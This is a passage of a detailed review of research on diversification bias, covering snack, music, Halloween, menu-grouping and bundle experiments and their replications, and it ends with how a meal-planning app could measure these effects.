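The best-known experiment on this question is in Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990). Participants received three snacks, one on each of three set days. Some picked all three on the first day, and 64% of them chose three different snacks. The rest picked each snack just before they got it, and only 9% of them chose three different ones.

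Simonson suggested that people choose more variety in advance because they may not know what they will want later, and because taking several different things may make the decision simpler. Neither reason has to be a mistake. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) gave the effect that name and argued that people plan more variety than they will later want. A gap between choices made in advance and choices made at the time establishes this only if the latter are the better guide to what people want. Planners should also end up less happy with what they get.

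*The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference* (Simonson and Winer, 1992) found a similar pattern in shop scanner data on yogurt. When shoppers bought more pots at once, they were more likely to take flavours they did not usually buy. Read and Loewenstein add that large purchases often contained flavours that the same family never bought separately.

Part of such a pattern can arise simply because larger baskets hold more pots. If each pot has a 10% chance of being an unusual flavour, regardless of what else the household buys, a basket of six has a 47% chance of containing at least one. A household that buys six pots may also be expecting guests. So the yogurt data fit the snack result, but they are weak evidence for it on their own.

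Shoppers who bought more pots of yogurt were also more likely to stay with their regular brand, which is odd if they simply wanted variety. In a laboratory experiment, Simonson and Winer traced this partly to supermarkets grouping yogurt by brand, which lets shoppers pick several flavours without switching brands.

### Seven versions of the snack study

Read and Loewenstein repeated the snack study with 378 students in 16 economics and history classes. The classes met weekly, so the *consumption interval*, the time between consuming one item and the next, was a week. The snacks on offer were a Snickers bar, Oreo cookies, milk chocolate with almonds, tortilla chips, peanuts, and crackers with cheese and peanut butter.

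Three groups made each choice at the time rather than in advance. The standard group did not know in the first week that more choices would follow. The reminder group knew from the start that it would make three choices, and could see its earlier ones on the form. The forecasting group made its first choice and then predicted the next two, but did not have to stick to its predictions.

Four groups of students chose all three snacks in the first week. One group simply chose. Another tasted a sample of every snack before choosing, a third knew they would get samples right after choosing, and the last began by imagining that they would get all three snacks immediately. The table covers the 339 students with usable records.

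| Group | Students | Same snack three times | Three different snacks | Mean number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 41 | 46% | 8% | 1.61 |
| At the time, with reminders | 50 | 50% | 16% | 1.66 |
| At the time, after forecasting | 48 | 38% | 31% | 1.94 |
| In advance | 56 | 18% | 45% | 2.27 |
| In advance, tasting first | 48 | 17% | 46% | 2.29 |
| In advance, tasting afterwards | 44 | 20% | 34% | 2.14 |
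| In advance, after imagining all three at once | 52 | 17% | 52% | 2.35 |

In the standard group that chose at the time, the snack a student took most often filled 80% of their three slots on average, compared with 58% in the standard group that chose in advance. A static learner would therefore infer strong favourites in the first group and weak ones in the second, although both groups came from the same university courses and chose among the same six snacks.

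The main comparison is less secure than it would be with the same number of independent students, because Read and Loewenstein assigned whole classes to each condition, two or three per condition, but analysed the students as if they were independent. Classmates may choose similarly because they copy each other, or because they are all hungry when class ends just before lunch. If their choices have a correlation of only 0.05, a class of about 21 students provides half as much information as the same number of unrelated students. Correcting for this would reduce the difference between the two standard groups from 4.6 to about 3.3 standard errors.

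That would still be a clear result, and the pattern across conditions supports it. Each of the four groups that chose in advance took more variety than any of the three that chose at the time. If the timing of the choice made no difference, the groups would split this way by chance once in 35 times.

The procedure could have widened the gap, because the experimenter displayed the six snacks on a desk in the first week only. Advance choosers could see the snacks while making all three choices, but the others made their second and third choices from a printed list. Seeing several tempting snacks together might encourage people to choose different ones.

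#### Harmless explanations

The experiment included the extra groups to test whether people have good reasons for choosing more variety in advance. If people vary their choices because they are unsure how much they like each snack, tasting everything first should reduce the variety they take. But the group that did so averaged 2.29 kinds, compared with 2.27 for the group that did not.

People might also choose variety to find out what the snacks are like, which is a form of novelty-seeking. Those who are about to get a sample of everything don't need to use a choice to find out. That group averaged 2.14, which is lower, but the difference could be due to chance. The group that tasted first had the same information and showed no drop.

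These tests would be more convincing with unfamiliar food. Most American students already know what a Snickers tastes like, so they learn little from a free sample. They also can't learn from it what they will feel like eating in two weeks, and that uncertainty may be a good reason to choose more variety.

The reminder group tested whether people who choose at the time want variety too, but forget what they had last week. Its members could see exactly what they had taken, and they still averaged only 1.66. This is the most useful control group because it removes an obvious handicap of choosing one at a time.

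Read and Loewenstein also doubted that variety makes choosing easier. In two further experiments, people chose four candy bars faster when all four had to be the same than when they could take any four. But people who must take four of the same bar make only one decision, so the result doesn't show whether people who are free to choose find it easier to take one of each than to work out which they like best.

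### What the planners wanted when the day came

In the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked the people who had chosen in advance whether they would prefer a different snack from the one they had picked for that day. Everyone got their original pick regardless of their answer.

Eighty-four people gave complete answers. The changes they wanted would have lowered the average number of kinds from 2.09 to 1.8. Of the 37 who wanted at least one change, 31 wanted changes that would have reduced their variety.

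Somebody who has planned three different snacks can't move towards more variety, so some of this shift might be expected even from random swaps. But swapping one of the later snacks at random for one of the other five would match a snack already in the plan only two times in five, far below the observed 31 out of 37. The students were mostly swapping towards something already in their plan.

These answers are the most direct evidence that planners choose more variety than they later want, but the question was hypothetical, and only 84 of the 200 students who chose in advance gave complete answers. Those 84 had planned somewhat less variety than the whole group, which averaged 2.27, and more than half of them (47) wanted no change.

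The changes also closed only part of the gap, since an average of 1.8 kinds is still above the 1.61 and 1.66 of the two groups that chose at the time without forecasting. Perhaps some people did not bother to revise a plan they couldn't change, or did not like to admit that they had chosen badly. They may also have become attached to the plan.

#### The order of the snacks

Another clue comes from students who took two of one snack and one of another, in the order AAB, ABA or BAA. If a person has fixed tastes and chooses independently each week, the three orders are equally likely, so ABA should occur a third of the time.

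Among people who chose at the time, in the standard and reminder groups, 10 out of 36 (28%) had the order ABA. This gives no sign that having a snack one week made anyone want it less the next. Among people who chose in advance, 49 out of 75 (65%) had that order. They spaced out their repeats, as they would if they expected to be tired of A in the second week.

Read and Loewenstein take this as evidence that the planners expected more satiation than they would have felt. It does suggest that they expected some. But a student who has already decided on two Snickers and one packet of Oreos loses nothing by putting the Oreos in the middle, so even a tiny expected benefit would be reason enough to do it. The order is therefore weak evidence of how much satiation the students expected, or of whether they chose the Oreos for that reason. They may simply have thought the plan looked tidier that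 way.

#### Forecasts that came true

The forecasting group's results complicate the idea that choices made at the time reveal what people really want. Its members predicted they would choose 1.90 kinds on average and later chose 1.94. This was fewer than the advance choosers took but more than the other two groups took when choosing at the time.

On average, then, people predicted quite well how much variety they would choose. Simonson had also asked some people to predict their later choices, and they predicted less variety than advance choosers took. He did not compare these predictions with choices made at the time, so it was unclear how accurate they were. People seem to know, at least partly, that they will want less variety than they choose in advance, and they say so when asked what they *will* choose.

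Read and Loewenstein also suggest that the forecasts matched the choices because people treated their forecasts as plans and carried them out. This would explain why the forecasters took more variety than the standard group, even though both groups chose one snack at a time and nobody reminded the forecasters of their predictions. If so, writing down a prediction in the first week changed what people chose two weeks later.

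The standard group's 1.61 and the forecasting group's 1.94 both came from students who chose a snack just before they got it. This difference weakens the case for treating choice at the time as a clean measure of appetite. Read and Loewenstein didn't ask for ratings, so the data don't show which group enjoyed its snacks more. The difference could also arise because each number comes from only a few classes.

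### Treating a week like a day

Read and Loewenstein attribute much of the gap to *time contraction*. When people plan ahead, they treat a long time between servings as if it were short, so they overestimate how satiated they will be. Eating three Snickers bars in a row is unappealing, and planners expect to feel the same way about three bars eaten a week apart.

They drew on the yogurt experiment mentioned earlier, from Kahneman and Snell's *Predicting a changing taste* (1992), in which people wrongly expected to tire of a daily yogurt. The participants also heard short pieces of music every day, and a pilot study used ice cream. The change in liking each person predicted was almost unrelated to the change that person experienced.

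So people were also poor at predicting whether they personally would tire of something. This may be more damaging than the general overestimate, because adjusting everybody's forecast by the same amount would not make individual forecasts accurate.

The experiment is weaker evidence for time contraction in particular, because someone could picture the one-day gap correctly and still not know that people can come to like plain yogurt. Read and Loewenstein suggest only that participants may have imagined a shorter interval than the real one.

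#### A formula for time contraction

The basket models described earlier leave out time. Read and Loewenstein use a similar formula with the time between servings added. For quantities $q_A$ and $q_B$ of two flavours, a person ranks baskets by

$$a_A\,q_A^{\,r} + a_B\,q_B^{\,r}$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the appeal of the first pot of each. The exponent $r$ works like the satiation parameter in those models, so a lower value means faster satiation. As the consumption interval $t$ grows, $r$ rises towards 1, where satiation disappears. A person who contracts time replaces $t$ with $\lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. One formula that behaves this way is

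$$r = 1-(1-r_0)\,e^{-\theta\lambda t}$$

Here $r_0$ is the exponent for eating everything at once, and $\theta$ is the speed of recovery. At $\lambda = 1$ the person judges the interval correctly, and at $\lambda = 0$ they plan as if they would eat everything in one sitting.

Suppose someone is planning three yogurts, one a week, and $a$ is 10 for strawberry and 8 for vanilla. $r_0$ is 0.5, and the gap between $r$ and 1 halves each day. After a week, $r$ is 0.996, so almost no satiation is left. If the person treats the week as a single day, they plan with an $r$ of 0.75.

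| Basket | What the planner expects | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three strawberry | 22.8 | **29.9** |
| Two strawberry, one vanilla | **24.8** | 27.9 |

The planner buys the mixture and loses 2 points. The planner understands both flavours and how tiring it is to eat three in a row, and is wrong only about the interval. The formula ignores the order of the pots, so it can't by itself explain why planners put the vanilla in the middle.

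#### Drawing attention to the interval

If people neglect the interval, they should choose less variety when something draws their attention to it. The group that first imagined getting all three snacks at once was meant to test this, and the prediction failed. These students chose 2.6 kinds on average in the imaginary case and then 2.35 for the real weekly snacks, the highest figure of all seven groups.

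Read and Loewenstein's explanation is that the students started from their high first answer and didn't adjust it enough. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. The figure of 2.6 also shows that planners take some account of the interval, since they chose less variety when the snacks were a week apart than when they imagined eating them all immediately.

The next two experiments used a milder contrast, between days and weeks. The 122 graduate students in Experiment 2 made hypothetical choices. Half chose three snacks for three consecutive days, then turned the page and chose again for three consecutive weeks. The rest answered in the opposite order. The 61 business students in Experiment 3 chose real snacks for three weekly classes. About half of them had first made a hypothetical choice for three days.

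| Group | Kinds chosen for three days | Kinds chosen for three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, days first | 2.32 | 1.90 |
| Experiment 2, weeks first | 2.22 | 2.17 |
| Experiment 3, days first | 2.27 | 2.00 (real) |
| Experiment 3, weeks only | – | 2.29 (real) |

The first answers in Experiment 2 averaged 2.32 for days and 2.17 for weeks, a difference that could easily be chance. People who answered for days first then chose much less variety for weeks, while people who answered for weeks first barely changed their answer for days. Read and Loewenstein predicted this, reasoning that someone who sees "weeks" first already plans as if for days and so has nothing to adjust when the question changes.

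Asking people the same question twice with one word changed can also hint that their answer should change. That alone would not explain the result, because the people who answered the question about weeks first got the same hint and hardly changed their answers.

With about 60 people in each group, the data can't rule out a real difference of 0.4 between the groups' first answers, which is as large as the drop after the contrast. The two groups' answers for weeks, 1.90 and 2.17, differ by about 1.8 standard errors. In Experiment 3, where the snacks were real, the corresponding answers, 2.00 and 2.29, did not differ significantly. (The article's text reverses the direction of this difference, but its table gives the direction clearly.) The effect was reliable only when Read and Loewenstein compared the same people's answers for days and weeks.

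They found a similar pattern in a question unrelated to satiation. People imagined two weekend trips, one to friends and one to a disliked aunt, and said which they would take first. When the trips were six months apart, 75% of those who had not yet considered another interval wanted to see the aunt first, compared with 39% of those who had just answered for trips a week apart. This makes it more plausible that people neglect intervals in general, unless something prompts them to compare intervals.

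Their explanation combines time contraction with choice bracketing, the tendency to treat choices differently when people face them together. They tested choice bracketing on trick-or-treaters at Halloween.

### Did the planners enjoy their choices less?

If extra variety is a mistake, it should reduce *experienced utility*, the enjoyment people have while consuming. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Which Is Better* by asking people how much they liked the sets they had chosen. In their first experiment, people made two choices between audio tracks and heard the chosen tracks one after the other. Those who made both choices in advance were more likely to choose a varied set, but people most liked the sets with little variety.

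Self-selection could explain part of this. People with a strong favourite are likely to choose it twice and enjoy it both times, while people who find both tracks mediocre have no reason to repeat either. The repeated sets would then get better ratings even if variety had no effect on anyone's enjoyment.

The second experiment used three gambles that differed in the chance of winning and in expected value, the average payout. People who chose in advance took far more of the gambles with a low expected value, and they enjoyed the outcome less. People don't become satiated on a gamble as they do on a snack, so they are unlikely to have chosen this way because they overestimated satiation. More likely, people vary their choices out of habit when they make several at once.

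#### Songs with and without pauses

Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, avoided the self-selection problem in their first experiment by setting how much variety each person got. They asked 106 members of an online panel to pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Each person then heard nine plays, either all of their top favourite or a random mix of the three. Some people heard the songs back to back, and others had a one-minute pause between them.

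People enjoyed the mix more when there were no pauses, but the single favourite more when there were. This was because pauses slowed the decline in enjoyment of the repeated song. Its rating after each play fell by an average of 3 points per play without pauses and 0.58 with them, and the smaller fall could be chance. Galak and colleagues call these figures standardised slopes, but a standardised slope of this kind cannot exceed 1, so they are probably points on the 101-point rating scale. Having people solve anagrams during the pause, rather than look at a progress bar, made no difference.

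This is the cleanest evidence that the best amount of variety depends on the interval, because people got their playlists at random. But the size of the effect is surprising. In the earlier experiment on favourite choruses, people's enjoyment had hardly recovered three weeks after twenty plays, which makes it harder to see how a minute between plays could almost prevent satiation. The two experiments differ in the number of plays and what people did during them, which may explain the discrepancy, but a reversal this strong after such a short pause needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

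#### Playlists that people made themselves

In the second experiment, 70 students heard a fragment of each of nine classical recordings, then made ten-piece playlists from them. Some chose all ten pieces in advance, and others chose each piece just before hearing it. The pieces again played either back-to-back or with a pause between them, this time of two minutes, during which the students did an unrelated task.

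People who chose in advance used 7.24 different pieces on average, and people who chose at the time used 6.67. The whole difference came from the playlists with pauses, since the two groups chose about the same variety when the music was continuous. Time contraction predicts this result, because imagining no interval between pieces causes no error when the music is continuous.

The planners also enjoyed their music less than the others did, but again only when there were pauses. This result comes from four groups of about 17 people each.

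Even people who chose at the time wanted plenty of variety and used most of the library. The planners overshot by about half a piece on average, or roughly one piece when there were pauses. The difference is much smaller than in the snack studies, where almost half of the people who chose at the time took the same snack every week.

Time contraction does not explain the earlier experiment with two audio tracks well. Read and colleagues played the tracks consecutively, so there was no time between them to contract, yet advance choosers still took more variety. The experiments differ in other ways, including whether people made two choices or ten, but something besides time contraction seems to have affected choices of the two tracks. The results with gambles also suggest that another factor is involved.

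#### Slideshows of beaches

In the third experiment, students filled the 16 places in a slideshow from 12 photographs of beaches, choosing either in advance or one at a time. The photographs appeared with no pause between them or with pauses of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. Galak and colleagues excluded twelve people who took so long that they had probably left their computers, leaving 138 in the analysis. Including the twelve did not meaningfully change the results.

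Overall, planners used an average of 9.63 different photographs, and people who chose at the time used 9.06. Planners chose about the same variety however long the pauses were, while people who chose at the time seemed to want less variety as the pauses grew. If that pattern is real, it illustrates the theory, since only the people who experienced the pauses while choosing responded to them.

The evidence that the gap between the two groups changes with the interval is thin. The test for this change gave a p-value of .098, above the usual threshold of .05. The gap was clearly significant only at 90 seconds; the p-values were .14 at 30 seconds and .09 at 60.

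Galak and colleagues also report a significant downward trend in variety among people who chose at the time (F = 2.92, p < .05). But they report p = .09 for the same F value in another comparison with more people, so the trend is significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a rise. That test is defensible because they had predicted a decline, but it makes the result look firmer than it is.

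The enjoyment results were stronger. On a scale from −4 to +4, people who chose at the time rated their photographs 1.34 on average, and planners rated theirs −0.06. The two groups' ratings were about equal without pauses, but clearly different with pauses of 60 and 90 seconds.

Variety alone probably didn't cause the difference in enjoyment. The planners saw about half a photograph more variety in a show of 16, yet they enjoyed it 1.4 points less on a nine-point scale. The other group also got to pick the next photograph after each tedious task, while the planners watched the photographs they had listed earlier. Choosing may be enjoyable in itself, and it lets people match the picture to their mood. Longer pauses would make the choice more welcome, which would produce the same pattern across intervals.

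Galak and colleagues do not report whether the planners with the most varied slideshows were the least satisfied, so the data don't separate the two explanations. The playlist experiment has the same problem. Both experiments are reasonably good evidence that people enjoy things more when they choose as they go, at least when there are breaks, but much weaker evidence that planners would have been happier with less variety.

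### Replications, and longer plans

Read and Loewenstein's first experiment is the closest thing to a direct replication of the original snack study. They offered similar snacks and found 45% against 8%, compared with Simonson's 64% against 9%. Nobody appears to have published a preregistered or independent direct replication since. Much of the later evidence also comes from Read and Loewenstein, who named the bias. Read took part in the 2001 experiments and Loewenstein in the 2011 ones.

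FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps a database of replication attempts. Its page for the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which published the snack experiment, lists 14 studies but not that one. Its *Journal of Consumer Research* page lists 38 studies but not the one on yogurt purchases. This means only that the database has no attempt on file for either study, so it doesn't count against their findings.

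*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated experiments by Fox, Ratner and Lieb on how the grouping of options affects the way people spread their choices. Its title can mislead, because the experiments do not compare choosing in advance with choosing at the time.

In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) argued from six studies that advertising breaks can make a programme more enjoyable, because they interrupt a decline in enjoyment that viewers don't foresee. The database records one failed replication. A single failure doesn't settle the matter, and results for television may not apply to playlists, but it is another reason for caution about how much a one-minute pause can restore enjoyment.

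We can be fairly confident that people often choose more variety in advance, at least when the items are snacks. The difference in the snack studies is large, it appeared among students at two laboratories, and reminders did not remove it. Planners would probably prefer less variety later, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the 37 students who wanted to change. The idea that the variety causes them to enjoy their choices less is still largely a guess.

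These findings all concern cheap things that people mostly like. A student who chose the wrong snack lost very little, so had little reason to think hard about the plan. Galak and colleagues expect the gap to disappear where people have firm habits or a very strong favourite. Somebody who drinks coffee every morning will probably order coffee for each of the next four Mondays.

The snack plans also covered only three servings, a week apart. That schedule seems to cause little or no satiation, so planners who expected it were wrong. They might have been right over a longer period. Galak and colleagues point to the home trial described earlier, in which people grew tired of a meat sauce they ate once a week for ten weeks. A household that includes several sauces in a ten-week dinner plan may be predicting its boredom accurately.

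## How much does the way a choice is presented change the variety chosen?

In the snack experiments, people who chose in advance were further from eating and also made all three choices together on one form. Time contraction concerns only the first difference. Choice bracketing is the idea that the second may matter in itself, because choosing several items together prompts people to take some of each, while choosing a single item prompts them to take the one they like best.

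### Two houses at Halloween

Read and Loewenstein tested bracketing on Halloween in 1993, at two neighbouring houses. Both offered children the same two chocolate bars, Three Musketeers and Milky Way, which look and taste similar. Some children could choose any two bars at one house, and the rest chose one bar at each house. All 13 children who chose two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who chose one bar at each house, only 12 ended up with two different bars.

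Less than a minute passed between visits to the two houses, and the children had no chance to eat the first bar before choosing the second. All the children went home with two bars to eat whenever they wanted. Both groups had the same reason to expect satiation, so neither satiation nor time contraction can explain the difference.

Fixed tastes can't explain it either. If a child picks Milky Way with probability $p$ each time, regardless of the previous choice, the chance of getting two different bars is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. The two-house group was close to that limit at 48%, which suggests that most of these children had little preference between the bars. Even if each child at the single house had a 50% chance of taking different bars, the chance of all 13 doing so would be 1 in 8,192. No values that a static learner could assign to the two bars would make this result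 likely.

Since the bars were so similar, the children gave up almost nothing by mixing them. The effect might be smaller if mixing meant replacing a bar they loved with one they only tolerated. The children may also have taken the offer as a hint to pick one of each, since they could take two bars and there were two kinds on the tray.

The experiment was small, and Read and Loewenstein assigned the children by the direction they were walking, not at random. They switched the directions after about an hour because too few children were coming from one side. If the children chose independently, chance would produce a split this extreme about once in 1,000 times. But children who go round together may copy one another, which would make the evidence weaker.

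### Seven replications, none of them about variety of goods

*Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) is a much larger test of bracketing. It repeated seven of the 18 studies in a 1999 review by Read, Loewenstein and Matthew Rabin, using 896 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. Six of the seven replications succeeded. The exception tested whether people respond differently to a bet when they decide on five bets at once.

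This is good evidence that presentation affects decisions in general, but most of the seven studies are about gambles, salaries and budgets. The review also covered the snack and yogurt studies described earlier, which do measure variety, but Wong and Feldman left them out because they classed them as field experiments.

Of the seven, the one closest to variety is about scheduling. People imagined spending two Saturdays on reading and gardening. They would read a novel by their favourite author one Saturday and a driver's manual the other, and they would plant bulbs one Saturday and pull up dandelions the other. When people planned the reading and gardening together, 42% put one pleasant and one unpleasant task on each Saturday, compared with 23% when they planned them separately.

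This doesn't show that seeing the choices together made people want a mixture. In the group that planned everything together, 69% of the tasks chosen for the first Saturday were pleasant. If people had decided on reading and gardening independently, with a 69% chance of putting the pleasant task first each time, 43% would have ended up with a mixture anyway. The other group put the unpleasant task first 84% of the time. This stronger preference for one order makes mixtures less likely, so the same calculation predicts 27% for that group.

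The order did change. When people planned everything together, 48% put both pleasant tasks first and 10% put both last. When they planned separately, the figures were 4% and 72%. Read and Loewenstein describe earlier research that found the opposite pattern, in which people who see a whole sequence tend to save the best for last. Wong and Feldman count the study as a success because mixtures became more common, as predicted, but such a large reversal between two very similar questions needs explaining.

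Another of the seven studies involves a weekly plan, but it measures how much people choose to eat rather than how much variety they choose. People imagined a week at a hotel that served free bread pudding, which was delicious but high in calories. In the original study, they ordered an average of 2.3 puddings when they ticked days on a single list, and 4 when the form separated weekdays from the weekend. Wong and Feldman found a much smaller difference, 3.37 against 3.96. (A table in their article gives 3.66 and 4.15, but the figures in the text fit the reported statistical test better.) When they gave each day its own page, people ordered about as many puddings as when the form separated only weekdays from the weekend.

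Wong and Feldman argue that researchers have never clearly defined "broad" and "narrow" bracketing. This makes it hard to predict, for example, whether seven dinners on a page the user has to scroll through would count as one set of choices or several.

### Groups on a menu

People also tend to spread their choices across whatever groups a menu uses. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, called this *partition dependence*. In one of their studies, business students chose snacks from a menu with three headings. For some students the headings were cookies, crackers, and fruits and vegetables; for others they were cookies and crackers, fruits, and vegetables. The headings influenced what the students chose. Someone who divides their picks evenly among the headings, and then evenly within each heading, would give cookies a third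 of their picks on the first menu and a sixth on the second.

Time can be divided into groups too. In another study, students spread a fixed number of free lunches over an academic year. The form split either the first or the second semester into quarters and left the other whole. Students put more lunches in the semester that was split.

A learner can mistake the effect of how options are grouped for a difference in taste. Suppose someone likes strawberry, peach and vanilla yogurt equally, and an app lists vanilla under one heading and the two fruit flavours under another. If the person spreads their picks evenly over the headings, and evenly within each, they take vanilla twice as often as strawberry. A static learner estimates a gap of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) in favour of vanilla. If the app listed strawberry alone and grouped vanilla with peach, the same person would seem to prefer strawberry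 to vanilla by the same amount.

Li, working with Gilad Feldman, repeated three of the six original studies online with 607 Americans. All three showed partition dependence, although it was weaker in the two for which Li gives effect sizes that can be compared with the originals. When people divided financial aid among income groups, the effect was 2.12 standard deviations, compared with 3.54 originally. When they divided money among funds, it was 0.43, compared with 1.34. The third study, about choosing wines, is the only one about things people consume, and its effect was about as clear as in the original.

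Fox and his co-authors found that people with more wine experience were less affected by the grouping, but Li found no such difference. Leonardo Cohen, whose review of Li's plan appears in PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), doubted that the number of bottles a person drinks is a good measure of expertise. If Cohen is right, we can't learn much about real experts from these studies.

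Li also measured people's desire for variety and found that it did not predict how much the grouping affected them. This is a problem for a learner that treats varied choices as a sign that a user likes variety, because the menu's headings may cause some of that variety.

#### Sweets in three bowls

Another of Fox and colleagues' studies has not held up as well. People chose five sweets from three bowls, two holding one kind each and the third holding two kinds side by side. Someone who spread their picks evenly over the four kinds would take half of the five, or 2.5 on average, from the two single-kind bowls, while spreading them evenly over the three bowls would mean taking two thirds, or 3.33. The original participants fell between these two figures.

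*Partition dependence in consumer choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which adults did the task. They took an average of 2.50, 2.59 and 2.49 sweets from the single-kind bowls. The first two experiments used chocolate bars and clear bowls, and the third used the original sweets and coloured bowls. Across all 219 adults, the average was about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7). The bowls therefore had at most about a quarter of the effect they would have if people spread their choices by bowl alone.

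Reichelson and colleagues suggest that the original students may have cared less about which sweets they got, or may have been tired, since they did the task during an hour of other experiments. The original result may also have been chance. Reichelson and colleagues don't dispute partition dependence in general. Named categories, like those on the snack menu, may have more influence than the bowls, which grouped sweets only by position.

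They also tested 80 children, who took an average of 2.70 sweets from the single-kind bowls. This looked like a weak effect of the bowls until the researchers excluded five children who had each taken five of the same sweet. Those children's favourites happened to be in single-kind bowls, and the average without these children was 2.55. So a few people's strong preferences can also be mistaken for an effect of layout.

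### Separate items and ready-made bundles

Shops and apps sell some goods as ready-made bundles and let customers assemble others one item at a time. In four experiments reported in *The offer framing effect*, Mittelman, Andrade and colleagues (2014) found that people chose more variety when they picked items one at a time than when they chose bundles.

O'Donnell, Critcher and Nelson (2023), in *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking*, argued that when people choose more variety by picking items one at a time, it is often because there are more ways to pick a mixture. For example, someone picking three roses one at a time, each orange or yellow, can do so in eight ways, such as orange, orange, yellow or orange, yellow, orange. Six of the eight (75%) give a mixed bouquet. A florist selling ready-made bouquets would probably show each combination only once, so only two of the four bouquets (50%)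 would be mixed. The same bouquets are available both ways.

O'Donnell and colleagues added two layouts to separate the effect of the number of routes to a mixture from the effect of the picking method. One showed ready-made bundles in every possible order, so six of the eight bundles were mixed. The other had people first choose two matching items and then a third of either kind, so only half the routes led to a mixture. They tested all four layouts with real five-cent donations to two charities (755 people) and with imaginary bouquets (1,914 people).

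| Layout | Routes that lead to a mixture | Chose both charities | Chose both colours of rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, each combination once | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Ready-made, every order | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| One at a time | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| A matching pair, then a third | 50% | 54% | 41% |

The number of routes explained the whole difference for the charities, where the method of picking had no effect, but only part of the difference for the roses. When the number of routes was the same, people who picked roses one at a time chose mixtures more often than people who saw every order (75% against 63%), while people who started with a matching pair chose mixtures less often than people who saw each combination once (41% against 50%).

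The pattern also appeared with three colours of rose. Only 16% of people chose a bouquet with all three colours when they saw each combination once, compared with 30% when they saw each combination in every possible order and 40% when they picked the roses themselves.

#### Why would the number of routes matter?

One possible reason is that people who don't mind which colour they get pick almost at random, and random picks produce more mixtures when there are more ways to choose one. In the two standard rose layouts, people chose mixtures almost exactly as often as random clicking would produce them (75% and 50%). Random clicking doesn't fit the other two layouts, where it would also produce 75% and 50% but people chose mixtures 63% and 41% of the time.

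O'Donnell and colleagues also tested whether the effect comes from people who aren't paying attention. In a study of jelly beans, 81% of people chose a mixture when they picked one handful at a time, compared with 72% when they picked from ready-made bundles. The difference was somewhat larger among people who said they liked the two flavours equally. These people also reported thinking slightly more about the choice than the others did.

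A second possible reason is that people take the layout as a hint about what the researcher expects. Participants in the rose study rated what they thought was expected of them on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no expectation either way and higher numbers meant a mixture. The average was 3.50 with fewer routes to a mixture and 3.95 with more. So on average, the layouts with more routes weakened a slight impression that people were supposed to choose three of the same, but didn't make them think they were supposed to mix. In the researchers' analysis, this impression accounted for only part of the effect on choices.

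The number of routes can't explain the Halloween result, because with two kinds of bar, half of the four possible sequences give two different bars whether a child takes both at one house or one at each of two houses. Bracketing and the number of routes therefore seem to be separate influences on variety.

#### When the effect reverses

With only two items, O'Donnell and colleagues found the opposite of the original effect. They asked people to choose two sodas, each Coke or Sprite, and designed both layouts so that half of the possible ways to choose gave one of each. Of the people who chose a ready-made pair, 42% took one of each, compared with 22% of those who picked the sodas one at a time.

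Mittelman and colleagues found more variety with single picks in a similar experiment. Their form asked people to complete "My first choice would be" and "My second choice would be". Someone could read this as a request to rank the two sodas, and would then name one of each. O'Donnell and colleagues got the same result with this wording, but the effect reversed when they made the wording clearer. For chocolate bars, the reversal could have been chance. They also failed three times to reproduce another of the original experiments, but they ran it online rather than with physical goods.

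Picking one item at a time may also change the preference the researcher wants to measure. Of people asked before choosing any sodas, 21% said they liked Coke and Sprite equally, compared with 13% of those asked after their first pick. Some people who have just chosen a Coke may decide that they must prefer it.

Pfeifer and Schreiner (2024), in *The offer framing effect: a replication and extension*, also found more variety with bundles than with single items. FORRT's database records this as a failed replication of the 2014 study. The finding agrees with the soda result, but not with the results for three roses or three handfuls of jelly beans. Whether single picks increase or reduce variety seems to depend on the number of items, the number of ways to arrive at a mixture, and sometimes the wording of the form.

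### What a weekly planner measures

When an app asks users to fill in a week's dinners on one screen, their choices partly reflect the layout, because most ways of filling the seven boxes produce a mixture. With only two dishes, there are 128 ways to fill the boxes, and only two of them (1.6%) repeat one dish all week. If the app instead listed each combination, regardless of order, as a ready-made plan, there would be eight plans, and two of them (25%) would contain a single dish. A user who clicked at random would appear to like variety much more in the first version.

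Layout can affect the data as much as a real difference in taste. In the rose study, the share of people choosing a mixture ranged from 41% to 75% depending on the layout. That is a difference of about 1.4 on the logit scale, roughly the difference in preference between strawberry and vanilla for someone who chooses strawberry 16 times out of 20. The roses were imaginary and people had little reason to prefer either colour, so the effect on real dinners may well be smaller.

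A service could measure the effect by randomly assigning users to different layouts that offer the same dishes for the same days.

| Layouts to compare | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| All seven days on one screen, or one day per screen in the same sitting | Bracketing |
| One day per screen in the same sitting, or one screen on each day | Choosing in advance |
| The same dishes under two different sets of headings | Partition dependence |
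| Ready-made plans showing each combination once, or in every order | The number of routes to a mixture |

The first comparison resembles the Halloween experiment, because both groups choose at about the same time for the same meals. It would probably understate the effect of bracketing, since people can remember Monday's dinner while they choose Tuesday's. The second comparison shows how much variety depends on when people choose, since both layouts present one choice per screen. A service that compared only a weekly form with daily choices would mix the effects of bracketing and timing, as the snack experiments did. The last comparison works best for short plans. Three dinners from two dishes make four combinations or eight sequences, but a week of dinners makes 128 sequences.

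The service would need nearly 400 people per layout to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of users who choose a mixture. Showing each person several layouts in different weeks would require fewer people, but their answers to one layout might affect their answers to the next, as happened in the snack experiments. Comparing different people in their first week is therefore safest.

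## Is the extra variety a mistake or a sensible hedge?

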